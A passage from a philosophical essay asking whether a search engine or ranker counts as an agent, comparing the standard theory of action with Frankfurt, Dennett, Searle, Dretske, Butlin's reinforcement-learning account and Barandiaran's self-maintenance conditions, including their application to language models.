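This answer changes the objection, which now depends on whether the soldier has reasons of their own besides the order, rather than on the order coming from outside. But the soldier's own reasons came from somewhere too, since nobody chooses to feel hunger or fear. Sheepdogs are an even clearer case. Shepherds bred them over many generations to gather sheep, so the goal came from people and serves people. Yet a sheepdog that slips out of the yard to round up the neighbour's flock is doing what the dog itself wants.

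A goal may fail to be a thing's own in two ways. Someone else may have given the thing its goal, as breeders did with the sheepdog, but this doesn't prevent agency. Or the goal may exist only in the people who use or make the thing, as a hammer's purpose exists only in the carpenter and the toolmaker. If a search engine's goal exists only in people, the critic is right to deny that it acts for a goal, but not because it needs a user, since a sprinkler with no user would also lack a goal of its own.

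One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine the people gone. A sheepdog alone on a hill will still try to gather sheep, while a hammer in an empty house isn't trying to do anything. If everyone at Google forgot tonight what the crawler was for, it would still follow links and slow down whenever a server returned errors. Whether it would still be aiming at anything depends on what having an aim requires, and on whether a machine can acquire one by learning.

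## Does a search engine have beliefs, aims or intentions?

Most philosophers of action would say that the forgotten crawler was aiming at something only if a mental state, such as a desire or an intention, made it follow links. A search engine has many internal states, such as index entries, click counts and scores, but philosophers disagree about what would make any of these a belief or a desire.

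### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established the standard conception of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces it to two claims. First, something is an action only if it is intentional under some description or derives from something intentional. Second, acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. If an officer presses a button meaning to ring for tea and sinks the *Bismarck* instead, the sinking is the officer's action by the first claim, because the officer pressed the button intentionally.

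The standard *theory* of action adds an account of what it is to act for a reason. It goes back to a 1963 paper by Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry also wants cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's account, the haircut is Larry's reason because that desire and belief *cause* him to go.

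Many causal theorists now add intentions to beliefs and desires. A person can want clean teeth and know that this requires a visit to the dentist, yet stay at home for months. Desire and belief leave open what the person will do, and an intention settles it. Davidson later accepted this too.

Other philosophers explain actions by their purposes and deny that such explanations are causal. They can find a person's purpose by asking what she would have done if things had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted of nothing, but not if it had been unhealthy, then health was her reason. We can ask similar questions about the pharmacy engine. It would have ranked the same pharmacy first even if the page had had no photographs, but perhaps not if the shop had been ten kilometres further away. This shows only that distance affects the score, just as the height of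 a hill affects the course of a river. Defenders of the purpose view can accept this, because they think the facts about what Mary would have done depend on her having a purpose.

### The climber and the spider

Davidson himself found a gap in the causal theory. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement and would also explain letting go on purpose, but he didn't let go on purpose. So the mental states have to cause the movement *in the right way*, and Davidson doubted that anyone could fully define what that is.

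Several causal theorists have tried to define the right way for a mental state to cause an action by how sensitive the movement is to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go of a rope would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would change his plan if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. If a climber's hands loosened from fright instead, they would loosen in the same way whatever the rope was like.

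Harry Frankfurt drew a more radical conclusion in 1978, that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens, whatever caused it. Di Nucci defends this view in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013). Guiding doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never intervene, but is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to correct it. The frightened climber can't control his hands in this way.

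On this account, even a spider can act. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* argue that the difference between a spider moving its legs and its legs merely moving is the same as the difference between a person raising an arm and the arm merely rising. They conclude that intention can't make the difference in either case, because spiders have no intentions. Another lecture, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions. The doubt is reasonable, since some jumping spiders take long detours to reach prey they can no longer see. But Frankfurt could make the same argument with a simpler animal, provided that some animal moves itself without intending anything.

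Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if something is ready to compensate for interference with it, and if the compensation and the interference have different explanations. The crawler nearly meets this description when it slows down for a server that returns errors, since a fault at the server explains the errors and the crawler's program explains the slowing. A fixed ranker fits less well because it computes a score for each page and stops, which leaves hardly any behaviour to correct.

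Frankfurt counts purposive movement as action only if the agent guides it. A person's pupils widen in the dark and narrow in the light, but a mechanism in the person guides them, not the person. We can apply this distinction to a spider to some extent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, walking across a table has a purpose *for the spider*. We have no comparable way to distinguish what the crawler guides from what a mechanism inside it guides. Frankfurt's theory is more useful for deciding when an agent is acting than for deciding which things are agents.

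It also has critics within the philosophy of action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds its recent versions problematic and prefers Anscombe's approach. But Di Nucci seems right that the climber example persuades us only because the climber has lost control, which suggests that action involves some kind of control.

### An index, a score and no intention

On the standard theory, a search engine could act only if something in it functioned as a belief, something else as a desire, and probably a third thing as an intention.

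The entries in a search engine's index are good candidates for beliefs. An entry for a pharmacy's opening hours, for example, can be true or false, and it affects what the engine does. If the owner forgets to update the hours for a holiday, the entry is wrong in much the same way as a belief can be wrong.

The score is a weaker candidate for a desire. It orders pages as preferences order options, but it doesn't lead the ranker to look for better ones. A person who wants a good pharmacy and finds three bad ones may keep looking, whereas a ranker puts the best of the candidates first, however poor they all are. The crawler does look for new pages, but not because the earlier ones scored poorly.

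Nothing in the engine seems to function as an intention. The woman had to choose one of three pharmacies, but the engine never chooses whether to answer her, because answering is all it can do with a query. Inventing reasoning for it, such as "people want useful pages, and this page is useful, so it goes first", wouldn't show that it reasons, since we could do the same for a coin-sorting machine. According to the encyclopedia, a system must not only have states with the right content but also be able to use that content as premises in reasoning. A weighted sum of logarithms combines numbers, and it's hard to see that as drawing a conclusion from what the numbers are about.

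So the engine does not act, according to the standard theory. This result is less impressive because the theory also excludes other things that seem to act. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude a cat stalking a bird. On a more modest reading, the theory describes intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds.

Our impressions can't settle whether a search engine has beliefs, aims or intentions. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as if they wanted things. Because we see desires even in triangles, seeing them in a search engine is weak evidence that it has any. We need another way to tell whether such states are real.

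### When treating something as a believer pays

Daniel Dennett's answer depends on how well we can predict a thing by treating it as rational. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for prediction. From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, people predict that a chess computer won't take their knight because it "knows" it would lose its rook.

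For Dennett, a thing counts as a believer only if we can use the intentional stance to reliably predict many of the things it does. Without this requirement, the stance might seem to work on everything, not just on people, birds and even clams. Dennett's example is a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, as predicted, but Dennett disqualifies it because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit.

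Dennett denies that this makes having beliefs depend on the observer, though it may sound that way. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so don't need the intentional stance. They can predict the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern in human behaviour.

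If we treat a search engine as a helper who wants to show people what they are looking for, we will predict that it takes "umass" to mean the University of Massachusetts and lists nearby pharmacies rather than ones in another country. Both predictions are right, and most users couldn't have derived them from the code. But we can make the same predictions from the design stance, knowing only that engineers built the engine to match queries with useful pages.

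The two stances give different predictions where an engine's design leads to mistakes that a helper would avoid. If somebody types "late shops not pharmacies", a helper would leave out pharmacies, but a formula like BM25, which rewards pages for containing the query's words, would tend to include them. Google's early click signal would have favoured a currency converter just for being first on the list, which a helper wouldn't do. In these cases we predict the results better by knowing the design. An engine that understood language well would make fewer such mistakes, so for Dennett the answer could change gradually as engines improve.

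Dennett's remarks about thermostats suggest a further shortcoming. We might grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but it has no concept of heat, and we could connect the same device to a water tank or a train. Its states become more definitely about heat as we give it more ways to learn about the room and respond to it. For example, it might see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. A search engine is lopsided by this measure, because it has a huge amount of information about pharmacies but can only put it on a list. The same ranker would sort recipes or patents just as well.

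*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a stricter rule, that we should explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if this unites cases that no single mechanism unites. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and its wanting food unites these cases. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A search engine does somewhat better, because it corrects spelling, groups duplicate pages and finds local results by different mechanisms, all of which help people find things. However, we can explain this unity by what the engineers wanted, without attributing wants to the engine.

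### Charges, coins and Panama

John Searle thought that only the engineers and users of a search engine really want or mean anything. He distinguished *intrinsic* features, such as an electron's mass, which exist whatever anyone thinks, from *observer-relative* ones. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* explains that, on this view, physical objects as such have no functions. A metal rod with a handle has its mass and shape intrinsically, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one.

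Searle applied the same reasoning to computers. Computing is defined in terms of 0s and 1s, but, as Preston reports the argument, being a 0 is not a physical property, so whether something computes always depends on an observer. The electric charges in Google's servers would then form an index, with one entry about a pharmacy, only relative to people. If everyone forgot what the crawler was for, the charges would move just as before, but nothing in the machine would aim at anything.

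Better results wouldn't change this verdict. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces perfect answers without understanding them. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 paper, cites it to support the view that agency is more than producing the right behaviour. On this view, a search engine that never listed a closed pharmacy again would be no closer to believing that a pharmacy is open.

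In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) illustrates the position he is attacking with something very like a search engine, a computer that contains an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. His opponents would say that it is only a tool, with no goal except the derived one of answering us correctly. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

His counterexample is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state that we can take to mean "quarter here". If someone ships the machine to Panama, it will also accept Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because they have the same weight and size. Once a local company has chosen the machine to detect these coins, the same state means "quarter-balboa here" and accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, even though nothing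 inside the machine has changed.

Searle could accept all of this about vending machines, but Dennett claims, more surprisingly, that it is also true of people. He imagines somebody who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping body. However cleverly the robot behaves, its goals derive from the sleeper's. But Dennett argues that evolution produced human beings as survival machines for their genes, so if the robot's goals are only derived, ours are too.

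This is a good reply to the claim that being made for a purpose prevents a machine from having aims. It doesn't show that any particular machine has aims, and Searle can insist that people differ from robots in being conscious, wherever their goals came from. Searle's argument about 0s and 1s is less convincing. People may have decided what the charges stand for, but once they have, they can't change which pharmacy comes first by interpreting the charges differently.

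### Learning what a signal indicates

Fred Dretske wanted a test that doesn't depend on observers at all. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that behaviour is action if thought governs it, and that this takes a history of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the test as three conditions:

- The system has internal states that are correlated with some feature of its environment.
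- The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly *because* the states are correlated with that feature.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a few, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever that state occurs. The state now causes pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske would say that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it and that its pecking is an action.

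A thermostat meets only the first condition. One of its states correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heater, but the manufacturer made that connection. A fixed ranker with hand-set weights fails for the same reason. The engineers, not the ranker, learned that its distance signal indicates how far away a pharmacy is, and they set the signal's weight accordingly.

Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter so much, when evolution or design can set up the same connection. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement, partly because without it thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin also suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. But under Dretske's requirement, a spider that spins its first web by instinct would not be acting, a conclusion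 Frankfurt would reject.

A ranker trained on clicks can meet all three conditions. Suppose people who search late at night mostly tap nearby pharmacies, and the ranker's weight for distance increases as a result. The distance signal now has more influence on the order of results because of what it indicates, and no engineer made that change.

It is less clear that the ranker passes Dretske's test when people tap a pharmacy because it was already at the top of the results. Their clicks then indicate where the engine had put the page rather than how useful it is, so correcting for position brings the ranker closer to Dretske's bird. Only a small part of Google's system would qualify, since engineers set almost all the signals by hand.

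The test doesn't require learning from clicks. If a ranker learns from examples that people have labelled, and engineers then freeze its rule and deploy it, its behaviour is still a product of learning. Dretske might not have welcomed this result. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this claim surprising, since Dretske had discussed artificial networks that learn.

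### Learning for the sake of what comes later

Butlin's main complaint is that Dretske's test is too easy. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training it receives an image, assigns a probability to each category, and then uses the correct label to adjust its weights. It develops a pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda". It has this pattern because of what the pattern indicates, so it passes the test. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It performs a function, but that isn't enough for agency, since a heart also performs a function without being an agent.

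In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to the consequences of its outputs. Systems trained by *reinforcement learning* have this sensitivity. They receive a numerical reward after each action rather than the correct answer, and each action also affects the situation they face next. One such system learned to play Atari video games as well as people do, with the screen's pixels as its input and the score as its reward.

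Its method was to keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward would follow in total from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrected the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = *R* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action that looks best there. The number γ, which is normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

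In a hypothetical game, climbing a ladder earns nothing, but grabbing the key at the top earns 10 points and ends the round. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, the system corrects each estimate by the whole error. When it first grabs the key, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so its estimate for grabbing the key rises to 10. The next time it climbs the ladder, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for climbing rises to 9. Climbing has never earned a point, but the system now climbs because doing so leads to the key.

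Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it has come to select its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how those outputs contribute to reward over a whole stretch of interaction. Such a system has the goal of getting more reward over that stretch, and we can judge its actions by whether they serve that goal.

Most click-trained rankers would fail this test. Butlin explicitly excludes programs that solve *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. In these problems, a program has to find out which of several levers pays best, but pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces at the next pull. The thesis *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* treats learning from clicks as a problem of this kind. A real ranker's output does affect its later input, because people click on what it puts first. To pass the test, though, the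 ranker would have to learn to *exploit* this effect, and engineers who correct for a result's position are trying to remove it.

A ranker could pass if its reward depended on a whole series of searches. It might then learn to show the woman a broad first list that got few clicks, because such lists tend to lead people to a better second query.

Engineers would choose the reward for this ranker, but the goal could still be its own, as with the sheepdog. Butlin cares whether the reward has shaped what the system does, and AlexNet has never learned from feedback to do one thing for the sake of another.

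### Objections to Butlin

A second article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023; in the first 2024 issue of *Mind and Language*), goes further and claims that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. It adds that we may reasonably say that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead act for reasons. This is close to the standard theory, because the model resembles a set of beliefs about what leads to what, and the expected reward partly functions as a desire.

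Butlin's emphasis on history has odd consequences. If engineers stopped a reinforcement learner from learning further, Butlin would still call it an agent, because its outputs would still come from the right kind of process. But if they trained a second program, the way AlexNet was trained, to copy everything the first one did, Butlin would not call the copy an agent, even if nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. Chai and Railton define an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, so they could classify both programs the same way if the two were alike inside. Butlin replies that we can't distinguish AlexNet from the Atari player by what happens inside them when they act, since neither does much reasoning then. That is a fair point about these two programs, but it doesn't show that history matters when two programs are the same inside.

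*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), also in *Mind and Language*, holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of what its actions would lead to. This test is stricter than Butlin's in one respect. The Atari player would apparently fail it, because it learns how good each action is without modelling the results, while a program that searches ahead would pass. The test may be more lenient in another respect. A ranker that estimated the chance of a click for each order it could display would have a small model of this kind, even if it never learned to do one thing for the sake of another. Google's engineers say that they avoid simply predicting clicks, so their ranker is at best a partial example.

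A further worry is that such tests depend heavily on the examples philosophers choose. *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) observes that most theorists begin with clear examples of agents, study how these are built, and generalise from there. A theorist will probably conclude that agents need intentions if they start with human beings, but not if they start with spiders. Butlin starts partly from the fact that computer scientists call reinforcement learners "agents" but not image classifiers. This is weak evidence because, as Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, the word has a separate technical use in computing. Butlin's explanation of how the two kinds of program differ is more useful than the label.

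### Six theories and two rankers

The theories give these verdicts on the two kinds of ranker:

| Theory | What it asks for | Fixed ranker, weights set by hand | Ranker trained on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | desires and beliefs, or intentions, that cause behaviour in the right way | no | no |
| Frankfurt | guidance by the agent itself | no | probably not |
| Dennett | success of the intentional stance | to a small degree | to a small degree |
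| Searle | meaning that does not depend on observers | no | no |
| Dretske | a state that controls behaviour, through learning, because of what it indicates | no | yes, where clicks reflect more than position |
| Butlin | learning that is sensitive to instrumental value | no | not usually |

These theories therefore largely support the premise that a search engine has no agency, at least for an engine that only returns a list. But their reasons differ in scope. Searle's would apply to any program, however its makers trained it. Dretske's and Butlin's would no longer apply if engineers changed how the ranker learns, and neither depends on whether a person types the query. Someone who thinks that no search engine could *ever* act has to accept Searle's reason or find another in something that all machines lack. Butlin deliberately sets aside one family of theories that offers such a reason,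 because they begin with living things.

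## Must an agent keep itself going, as living things do?

Some theorists consider a bacterium a clear case of an agent because it keeps itself in existence through what it does, even though it has no beliefs or intentions and nobody trained it. If agency requires this kind of self-maintenance, a search engine may not qualify, regardless of who uses it or where its symbols get their meaning.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared definitions of an agent from robotics, biology and computer science, including Franklin and Graesser's. Many of these definitions rely on words such as "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. Barandiaran and colleagues derived three conditions from this idea. An agent must mark itself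 off from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its activity there (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by its own norms (normativity).

### Desks, divers and tremors

An agent has to draw its own boundary. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp may make up somebody's workplace, but only that person's use of them makes them one thing. The parts of a clock hold together physically, but Barandiaran and colleagues think we still need an observer to say what belongs to the clock *as a clock*, because that depends on what people use it for.

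It is harder to say what makes something the source of an activity. Supplying the energy can't be the answer, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. Nor can we always find the source by checking which changes come first. Apart from a split second at the edge of the cliff, a person diving into the sea moves much like a person who has fallen off. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker idea, that an agent *modulates* its interaction with the environment. In slightly simplified notation:

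*dS*/*dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*dE*/*dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time, where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. *Q* stands for the conditions under which they affect each other, such as whether there is solid ground underfoot. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent's own state sometimes changes some of these conditions, as when the diver pushes off and free fall begins. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable, so the source can't always be identified from the equations.

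The tremors of Parkinson's disease show why norms matter. They come from the person's own body, but they don't serve any goal or norm of that person's, so they aren't actions. A kitten warmed by its mother is the reverse case. The warmth meets the kitten's own need, but the mother provides it. The verdicts on these and other cases are:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent here? |
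|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits | no |
| Person with a tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is about the particular interaction. Someone with a tremor is still an agent when making tea.

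### How a cell comes to have norms

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, explains where a cell's norms come from, using a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells. It runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is the material of the membrane. Each turn of the cycle uses one food molecule and leaves two molecules of A where there was one. It also produces a piece of membrane, which encloses the reactions and controls how fast food enters. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cell can replace it. If food enters too quickly, the cell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the cycle stops. Some rates are therefore good or bad *for the cell*, whether or not anyone observes it.

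A tornado also helps to sustain itself, since the pattern of whirling air keeps drawing in the air that forms it. But it can't do anything to survive when the weather changes. A bacterium can help itself survive by changing how its flagella (the threads that propel it) rotate, so that it tends to move towards more sugar, which keeps its metabolism running.

The full definition generalises from such cases. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

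### Jonas and borrowed identity

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1968 that an artefact has its identity only because people grant it one. A ship with new planks is still the same ship because people remember it and keep treating it as the same ship. Barandiaran and colleagues build a regress argument on this. Whoever picks out the ship as a single thing must already be a single thing. If that observer's identity also came from an observer, the second observer would need a third, and so on without end. Some identity must therefore be, as Jonas put it, "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Jonas found this kind of identity in organisms, which keep their organisation while constantly replacing their matter.

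The regress shows that not every identity can come from an observer, but it doesn't show that an *agent's* identity can't. It stops once one observer has an identity of its own, and that observer could then give identities to any number of ships and search engines. To exclude these from agency, we would need a separate reason why a thing that gets its identity from an observer cannot act. The protocell suggests a better reason than the regress, because the processes that form its boundary also determine what is good or bad for it. A thing without a boundary of its own may therefore have no norms of its own.

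### The engine and its data centres

A search engine meets part of the individuality condition, because each of its parts depends on another and supports another. Its crawler supplies the index, the index supplies the ranker, and people's clicks on the ranker's lists influence what the crawler fetches next. But unlike a cell's reactions, the parts wouldn't run down if separated. If the ranker stopped, the crawler could go on fetching pages, and the index would go out of date but wouldn't fall apart. It's also unclear whether "the engine" includes the servers, the power supply or the engineers, because people draw that boundary differently for different purposes.

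A defender of the engine could reply that data centres monitor and repair themselves. Software detects a failing disk, copies its data elsewhere, restarts crashed programs and moves work to other machines, often before an engineer notices. The defender could also point out that cells need supplies from outside too. Machines can therefore do some of their own maintenance, but people still make and replace the disks, whereas a bacterium builds its own membrane. Barandiaran notes that machines such as robots need human beings for their design and continued existence.

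That difference could shrink as repair becomes more automatic. A more serious problem is that the repairs have little to do with searching. A bacterium's swimming feeds the metabolism that makes swimming possible, but the software copies the data from a failing disk the same way whether the woman finds an open pharmacy or a locked door. By this definition, the repair software is a better candidate for agency than the ranker.

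Searching indirectly helps keep the engine running. Good results attract users, advertisers pay to reach them, and the money buys electricity and new servers. But this loop depends on managers, staff and customers, so it supports the case for the firm's agency more than the engine's.

The search engine meets the asymmetry criterion better than it meets the others. When a site's server returns errors, the crawler visits it less often, which changes the conditions under which the two interact. The ranker does less to change the conditions of its interactions, since it mostly turns a query into a list.

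The search engine does worst on norms. Listing a closed pharmacy was a failure by the woman's standards and by Google's, but it didn't harm the engine. A ranker trained on clicks does change after a poor result, but Barandiaran and colleagues would still not count it as an agent, because they don't accept optimising a function fixed from outside as a model of agency. An assigned goal need not be a problem in itself, since they allow that a person can adopt a social norm and be better or worse off for following it. The ranker differs from that person because, although fewer clicks may change its weights, no set of weights is better or worse for the ranker itself.

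### Language models

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same conditions to large language models. It concludes that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

As with the search engine, it is hard to say what the individual would be. The candidates include the text being processed, the mathematical operations that transform it, and the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever the text is about. The norms come from outside, because developers choose the error that training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often detect a mistake in its own answer when asked, but otherwise doesn't. This evidence is dated, since developers now build self-checking into models that reason step by step, as the paper mentions. The argument about norms doesn't depend on it, though, because a model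 could correct every mistake without any of them having been bad for the model.

It is less clear whether the model meets the asymmetry condition, which requires an agent to be a source of activity. A prompt starts the model, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. When developers add memory, planning and tools, the model's own output has more influence on what it does later. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this brings the model closer to meeting the condition.

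They call language models automatic but not autonomous. An automatic system can work without human intervention, while an autonomous one also defines its own identity and norms. They also distinguish an *operation*, whose purpose comes from outside, from an *action*, whose purpose comes from the agent. A *task* is something that either a machine or a person can do. In these terms, ranking pages is a task, which is an action when a librarian does it and an operation when a search engine does.

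Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that this result depends heavily on the choice of theory. They say that if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that such systems are agents.

### Does the definition simply exclude machines?

A critic can object that these theorists modeled their definition of agency on living things, so it excludes every present machine from the start. Applying it to a search engine would then tell us nothing new.

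Barandiaran and colleagues reply that life is enough for agency but not necessary. They require a network of processes organised in a certain way, and those processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices. Researchers have since looked for such organisation in a simulated robot, where some patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves.

The reply answers the objection that the definition rules out machines in principle. It also makes the definition harder to apply, because self-sustaining patterns are common. Google's early click signal could have produced one by reinforcing the existing order of results. Such a pattern is more like a tornado than a bacterium, because it does nothing to preserve itself when an engineer corrects for the effect of position on clicks.

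Some actions do not seem to help maintain the agent. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet stinging looks like something the bee does. We could say that the colony is the agent, or that the sting preserves some other pattern. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly trace human goals to preserving an identity made up of habits, such as being a philosopher. But if we may always look for another level at which something survives, the requirement excludes very little. Self-maintenance explains well how a simple creature can have norms without a mind, but there is much weaker support for the claim that nothing else could give a thing norms.

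### Steward on settling what happens

The philosopher Helen Steward also takes animals as the central case, but she emphasizes that they settle what happens. A cat that sees a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it, but it can still go left or right around a flowerpot and pounce earlier or later. Steward thinks these matters are open until the cat moves. Like Frankfurt in his spider example, she objects to theories that fit only creatures with elaborate intentions.

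Steward uses this view to argue against determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Eagle, in an *AJP Book Note* on her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), sets out the argument, which in other words runs:

1. If determinism is true, only one future is possible.
2. If animals move themselves, more than one future is possible.
3. Animals do move themselves.
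4. So determinism is false.

A fixed ranker would have nothing to settle, because its rule already determines the order. Adding a random number wouldn't help, since chance would then settle the order. Steward also thinks we naturally regard a cat, but not a computer, as having a body that it controls.

A critic can raise the same problem about the cat. If nothing beforehand determined that it would go left, we need some reason to credit the movement to the cat rather than to chance. Steward answers that the whole animal has the power to move or not to move, and that this power isn't just a matter of events inside it. Her opponents dispute that such a power exists.

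Eagle doubts that our ordinary concept of agency includes such a strong notion of settling. He argues that we would still call animals agents if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in an animal's body. He compares this with adaptation. People once thought that well-adapted animals needed a designer, and after Darwin they dropped that belief but still called the animals well adapted. Douskos (2013), in *Settling and bodily control*, also finds the range of things that Steward counts as agents problematic. Eagle's point seems right, so following fixed laws shouldn't by itself disqualify a search engine from being an agent.

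### The woman and the engine as one agent

The engine might still be part of a larger agent. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a person and a machine can together meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. Tomczyk starts from the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, according to which a person and a device form one cognitive system if each continuously affects the other.

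According to Tomczyk, a person and a device mark themselves off as a new system when the person begins to use the device. This system is the source of its own activity and pursues something of value that comes from within it. Tomczyk concedes that the pair meets these conditions through its human part, and that intention and responsibility belong to the person alone. But the processes that carry out the task involve both parts, and on this view the initiative can lie anywhere in the system. Because the pair as a whole isn't alive, Tomczyk also takes it as evidence that an agent need not be a living thing.

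Tomczyk supports this with Fred Cummins's point about the kitten. If we treat the whole cat family as one system, the source of the warmth is inside it, and the family can meet all three conditions. Which agents we find therefore depends partly on what we choose to treat as one system.

The woman and the engine are a poor example of continuous influence. She sent one query, received one list and tapped one result. A better example would be a twenty-minute search in which each list changed her next query, or an engine that suggested words while she typed. Barandiaran and Almendros describe something similar in writers whose software keeps suggesting the next words. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly between the person and the machine, and the writer may accept a phrase as her own even though she didn't write it.

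Even continuous influence seems too little to create a new agent. The woman's shoes and her steps affect each other all the way to the pharmacy. If she already meets every condition by herself, including the shoes or the engine adds nothing to the argument. She and the engine also don't fit the full definition well together, since the engine's processes wouldn't run down without her.

Letting the observer choose the boundaries also brings back the difficulty that Jonas's argument was supposed to remove. Tomczyk can answer that the observer chooses only which system to examine, not whether it meets the conditions. That answer works for a bacterium, which maintains its membrane whatever we decide to examine, but it works less well for a woman and a search engine, which we treat as a pair mainly because we are interested in how she found a pharmacy.

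If Tomczyk is right despite this, the engine still isn't an agent, any more than the woman's eyes are. But the engine's ranking would be part of what the larger agent did. Needing a user would then be no reason to discount the engine's contribution, since the engine could be part of that agent only through a user.

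## Can tests of behaviour tell an agent from a device?

Theories about minds and living things disagree about what an agent must have inside it. Computer scientists often define agents instead by what a system takes in and what it does in response. The best-known definition of this kind comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. In the 1995 version, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, a thing is an agent if we can view it as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors.

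A thermostat qualifies, with its thermometer as the sensor and the heater switch as the effector. So does the pharmacy engine, which receives queries and changes what is on the woman's screen. But a pocket calculator qualifies too, because we can view its keys as sensors and its display as an effector. Russell and Norvig sort agents by ability, from simple reflex agents such as thermostats up to learning agents, which improve with feedback. This helps people who design programs, but Russell and Norvig assume that everything they sort is an agent.

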